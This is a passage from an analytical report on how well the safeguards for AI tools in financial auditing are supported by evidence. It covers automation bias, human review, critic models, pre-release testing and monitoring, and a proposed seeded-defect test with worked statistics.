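| AS 1105, new paragraph on electronic information | Binding for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 | Auditors of US-listed companies |
| QC 1000, on firms' quality control | Binding from 15 December 2026 | Firms under the PCAOB |
| ISQM (UK) 1, on firms' quality management | Binding | UK audit firms |
| Revised ISA 500 | Proposal, open for comment until 15 December 2026 | Auditors under international standards |
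| FRC guidance | Advice | UK audit firms |
| AICPA practice aid | Advice | US auditors |

The IAASB aims to finish the revised standard in the last quarter of 2027. It would take effect about 18 months later, for accounting periods that begin around the middle of 2029. Firms will probably have replaced today's models several times by then.

The quality standards may matter more in the meantime. ISQM (UK) 1 requires a firm to run a system that gives reasonable assurance that its audits meet professional standards, and the FRC presents certification of AI tools as one way firms do this. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission gave final approval to QC 1000 in November, according to CPA Practice Advisor. A firm's duties under these standards could be a reason to measure how many defects its tools miss, although none of the texts described here sets a minimum detection rate.

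### How well the evidence supports each safeguard

**Awareness of automation bias** has the weakest support. The FRC wants training to cover the bias and ways to avoid it, but does not say which ways work. In ICAEW's *How helpful is FRC's guidance on generative and agentic AI?* (2026), Daniel Clark, who chairs the institute's technology board, complains that the FRC confines the subject to one paragraph. The term appears elsewhere in the guidance, but mostly as something to be aware of, so his complaint is fair in substance. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had taken a 20-hour course on language models and still did much worse when the advice was wrong. Warnings about particular answers have better support, since the traffic-light warnings that Qazi's team tested raised physicians' scores.

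**Competent human review** helps, but less than the guidance implies. The FRC wants reviewers with enough expertise to recognise a deficient output. When radiologists were given wrong suggestions, the more experienced ones did better, but even the most experienced group graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly. In *EduPanel*, experts who checked a model judge caught 44 per cent of the planted errors. A firm that relies on its reviewers to catch nearly all errors should test whether they do.

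Guidance differs on how much AI output people should review. CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 2*, written for accountants in California, calls for people to explicitly verify all AI outputs. The FRC allows less review. In its contract example, people check individual scores only when the model flags them as uncertain. Jain's fact-checking study gives this approach some support, because the model was much less accurate on sentences where its confidence was low. But relying on an incomplete personnel list won't lower a model's confidence, so the resulting errors won't be flagged. The stricter rule also has a drawback, because a firm that must verify every output of a tool that reads 10,000 contracts will either stop using the tool or verify carelessly.

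**Forming an independent view first** plausibly helps auditors, but this is unproven. The FRC says only that a review may involve an independent view, not whether the auditor should form it before seeing the model's output. In the one trial that compared the two orders, clinicians did about equally well either way, but they did not have to search a long file and notice that something was missing. For now, the best reason to adopt the practice is that it leaves a written record of what the auditor found unaided.

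**Citing sources** makes invented facts easier to catch, and that alone justifies it. The FRC also expects a model to invent less if it must cite something for every statement. That may be true, but in Chanda's experiment misleading citations seemed to make bad advice more convincing. Training should therefore teach auditors to check whether the cited passage proves the statement, not just whether the passage exists. The evidence is mixed on the FRC's related suggestion that tools should explain their reasoning.

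**A second model as critic** is more useful than the correlation figures might suggest. The FRC writes that a different model can find problems the original missed, and that even the same model, given different priorities, can provide meaningful review. Suppose two models each miss 20 defects in 100. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same 4. With the average correlation of 0.39 that Kohli measured between models, both would miss about 10. With the 0.53 that Scarinci's team found between different prompts for one model, both would miss about 12. The second pass would therefore find a meaningful share of the 20 defects the first one missed, about 8 to 10.

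The FRC goes too far only when it calls the second model's review "independent", especially for defects that leave no trace in the file. The second model also needs the evidence, because it cannot detect a ticket that the first model skipped if it receives only the draft worksheet. A firm has to count the extra false alarms too, because an auditor with two lists to check has less time for her own search.

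**Testing before use** is indispensable because no other safeguard shows how often a firm's tool fails. The FRC recommends tests on ordinary, unusual and varied cases and on known weaknesses, and the imaginary firm in its guidance refines its prompts after early failures. That firm should then test the final prompts on files it has not used before, because prompts can do much worse on new material, as one of Liu and Gao's did. It should also repeat each test, since even the best model in *FinancialAuditBench* often passed a workpaper on one run and failed it on another.

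The guidance mostly concerns tests of the tool's own output. A firm also has to test auditors while they use the tool, because the experiments on people show that it cannot safely assume auditors will accept every true finding, reject every false one or search just as hard for anything the tool missed.

**Monitoring after release** has a strong rationale but almost no direct evidence. A supplier can change the model behind a tool, and waiting for complaints is not enough because people don't report defects they haven't noticed. The FRC suggests certifying a tool again after any update that materially alters its performance. Clark points out that most AI tools in audit are features of products that firms already buy, and he wanted more advice on what to ask the vendors. The FRC's 2025 review found that none of the six largest firms formally measured how their tools affected audit quality.

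### When a tool with more errors may still be better

The FRC argues that a firm may sometimes accept a higher risk of faulty output. An audit is meant to reduce audit risk, which is roughly the chance that the auditor approves accounts that are materially wrong. A new procedure that fails more often than the old one can still be the better choice if it reduces audit risk much more when it works.

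For example, if six of the 240 leavers' accounts were closed late, a random sample of 25 would miss all six about half the time. A model that reads every ticket but has a 50 per cent chance of overlooking each late closure would miss all six only 1.6 per cent of the time (0.5 to the sixth power), provided that its errors are independent. The model is therefore far better at detecting whether the control failed at all, despite its errors.

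The proviso is crucial. If all six tickets come from one office with an unusual date format, for example, the model might misread the whole batch half the time. It would still overlook half of the late closures on average, but it would have a 50 per cent chance of missing all six, which is no better than the sample. The auditor could be worse off, because 240 ticks look more convincing than 25. The FRC does warn that a firm's method must not overstate how persuasive an output is.

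To show that the exchange is worthwhile, a firm would need detection rates for the old and new procedures on the same files, broken down by the type and seriousness of defect. It would also need to know whether the model's misses are concentrated in particular clients' files, as in the date format example. It should count only defects that remain in the auditor's final findings, because a warning she dismisses does not reduce risk, and it should record the hours spent on false alarms. A firm can count how many known defects each procedure finds even if it is impossible to compare their persuasiveness numerically, as the FRC thinks it may be.

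### A test with 60 seeded defects

A firm could copy 12 finished audit files and plant five defects in each copy, 60 in all. Twenty might be contradictions, such as two different closing dates for one account, 20 might be skipped steps, such as a test that covers only nine months of the year, and 20 might be omissions, such as leaving out the contractors. Two specialists should agree beforehand that an auditor ought to report each defect. The firm should also include some unaltered files to measure false alarms.

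Half of the auditors review files 1 to 6 model-first and files 7 to 12 independently, and the other half do the reverse, so each auditor uses both workflows without seeing the same file twice. Both workflows get the same total hours, including the time to merge the lists. In the independent reviews, the software saves the auditor's own list before it shows her the model's.

Suppose that the final findings from model-first review include 45 of the 60 defects. The detection rate is 75 per cent, but another 60 defects of the same kinds would give a somewhat different figure. The Wilson interval, a standard method for proportions, expresses this uncertainty:

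interval = [p + z²/(2n) ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate (0.75), n is the number of defects (60), and z is 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence. The interval runs from 63 to 84 per cent, so the observed rate is consistent with a true rate of 65 or 80 per cent, but not 50 or 95 per cent.

The true uncertainty is larger because defects in the same file are not independent. An auditor who is tired or confused by one client may miss several at once. If detections within a file have a correlation of 0.1, the formula for the effective number of reviewers also applies here, and 60 defects in groups of five are equivalent to 60/(1 + 4 × 0.1), or about 43, independent defects. The interval widens to between 60 and 86 per cent. Results for one kind of defect are even less certain. If the reviewers found 10 of the 20 missing items, the interval would run from 30 to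 70 per cent even without clustering.

Suppose independent review found 51 of the same 60 defects. Both workflows found 41, independent review alone found 10, model-first review alone found 4, and both missed 5. If the order of work made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 4 would occur about 18 per cent of the time. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of this size, the firm would need about 180 defects, and more if the defects cluster.

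The firm can also use the saved lists to learn why the workflows differ. Suppose the model found 40 of the 60 defects, and the auditors kept all 40 in both workflows. The workflows then differ only in how many of the other 20 defects the auditors found. Auditors who worked independently found 11 of these, and auditors who saw the model's list first found 5. Both groups had the same 20 defects to find, so difficulty cannot explain the gap. Deference to the model or lack of time probably does. If both groups had found only 5, the firm would have more reason to look for a different kind of reviewer than to change the order of work.

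### How seeded defects differ from real ones

The main weakness of this test is that it covers only the defects somebody thought to plant. If nobody at the firm thinks to remove contractors from a personnel list, the test will not show whether the auditors or the model would notice that omission, though both may score well on everything else. Planted errors may also be easier to notice than real ones, because a real error often has effects elsewhere in the file that the person planting it forgets to reproduce. Auditors who know they are being tested may also search harder than they would during a routine audit in the busy season.

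A firm can reduce the problem by basing its test defects on its own past failures and on inspection findings, though inspectors mostly find defects that are visible in the documents. It should ask people outside the team that built the tool to choose the defects, and should write new ones for each round so that nobody can tune the prompts to the old ones. It must also keep the test files strictly separate from live audits.

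Real files offer a partial check. The FRC describes limited releases in which teams often carry out the traditional procedure in full alongside the new one. If the auditor and the model record their findings separately, the firm can estimate how many defects both missed, using a method that ecologists use to count animals:

estimated total = (auditor's defects × model's defects) / defects found by both

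If the auditor finds 40 real defects, the model finds 45 and 30 of these are the same, the estimated total is 60. Together they found 55, so about 5 remain. The formula assumes that the auditor and the model miss defects independently. If they tend to miss the same ones, their findings overlap more and the estimate is too low. The estimate also leaves out defects that neither could have found in the file, so the firm should treat 5 as closer to a minimum than a best guess.
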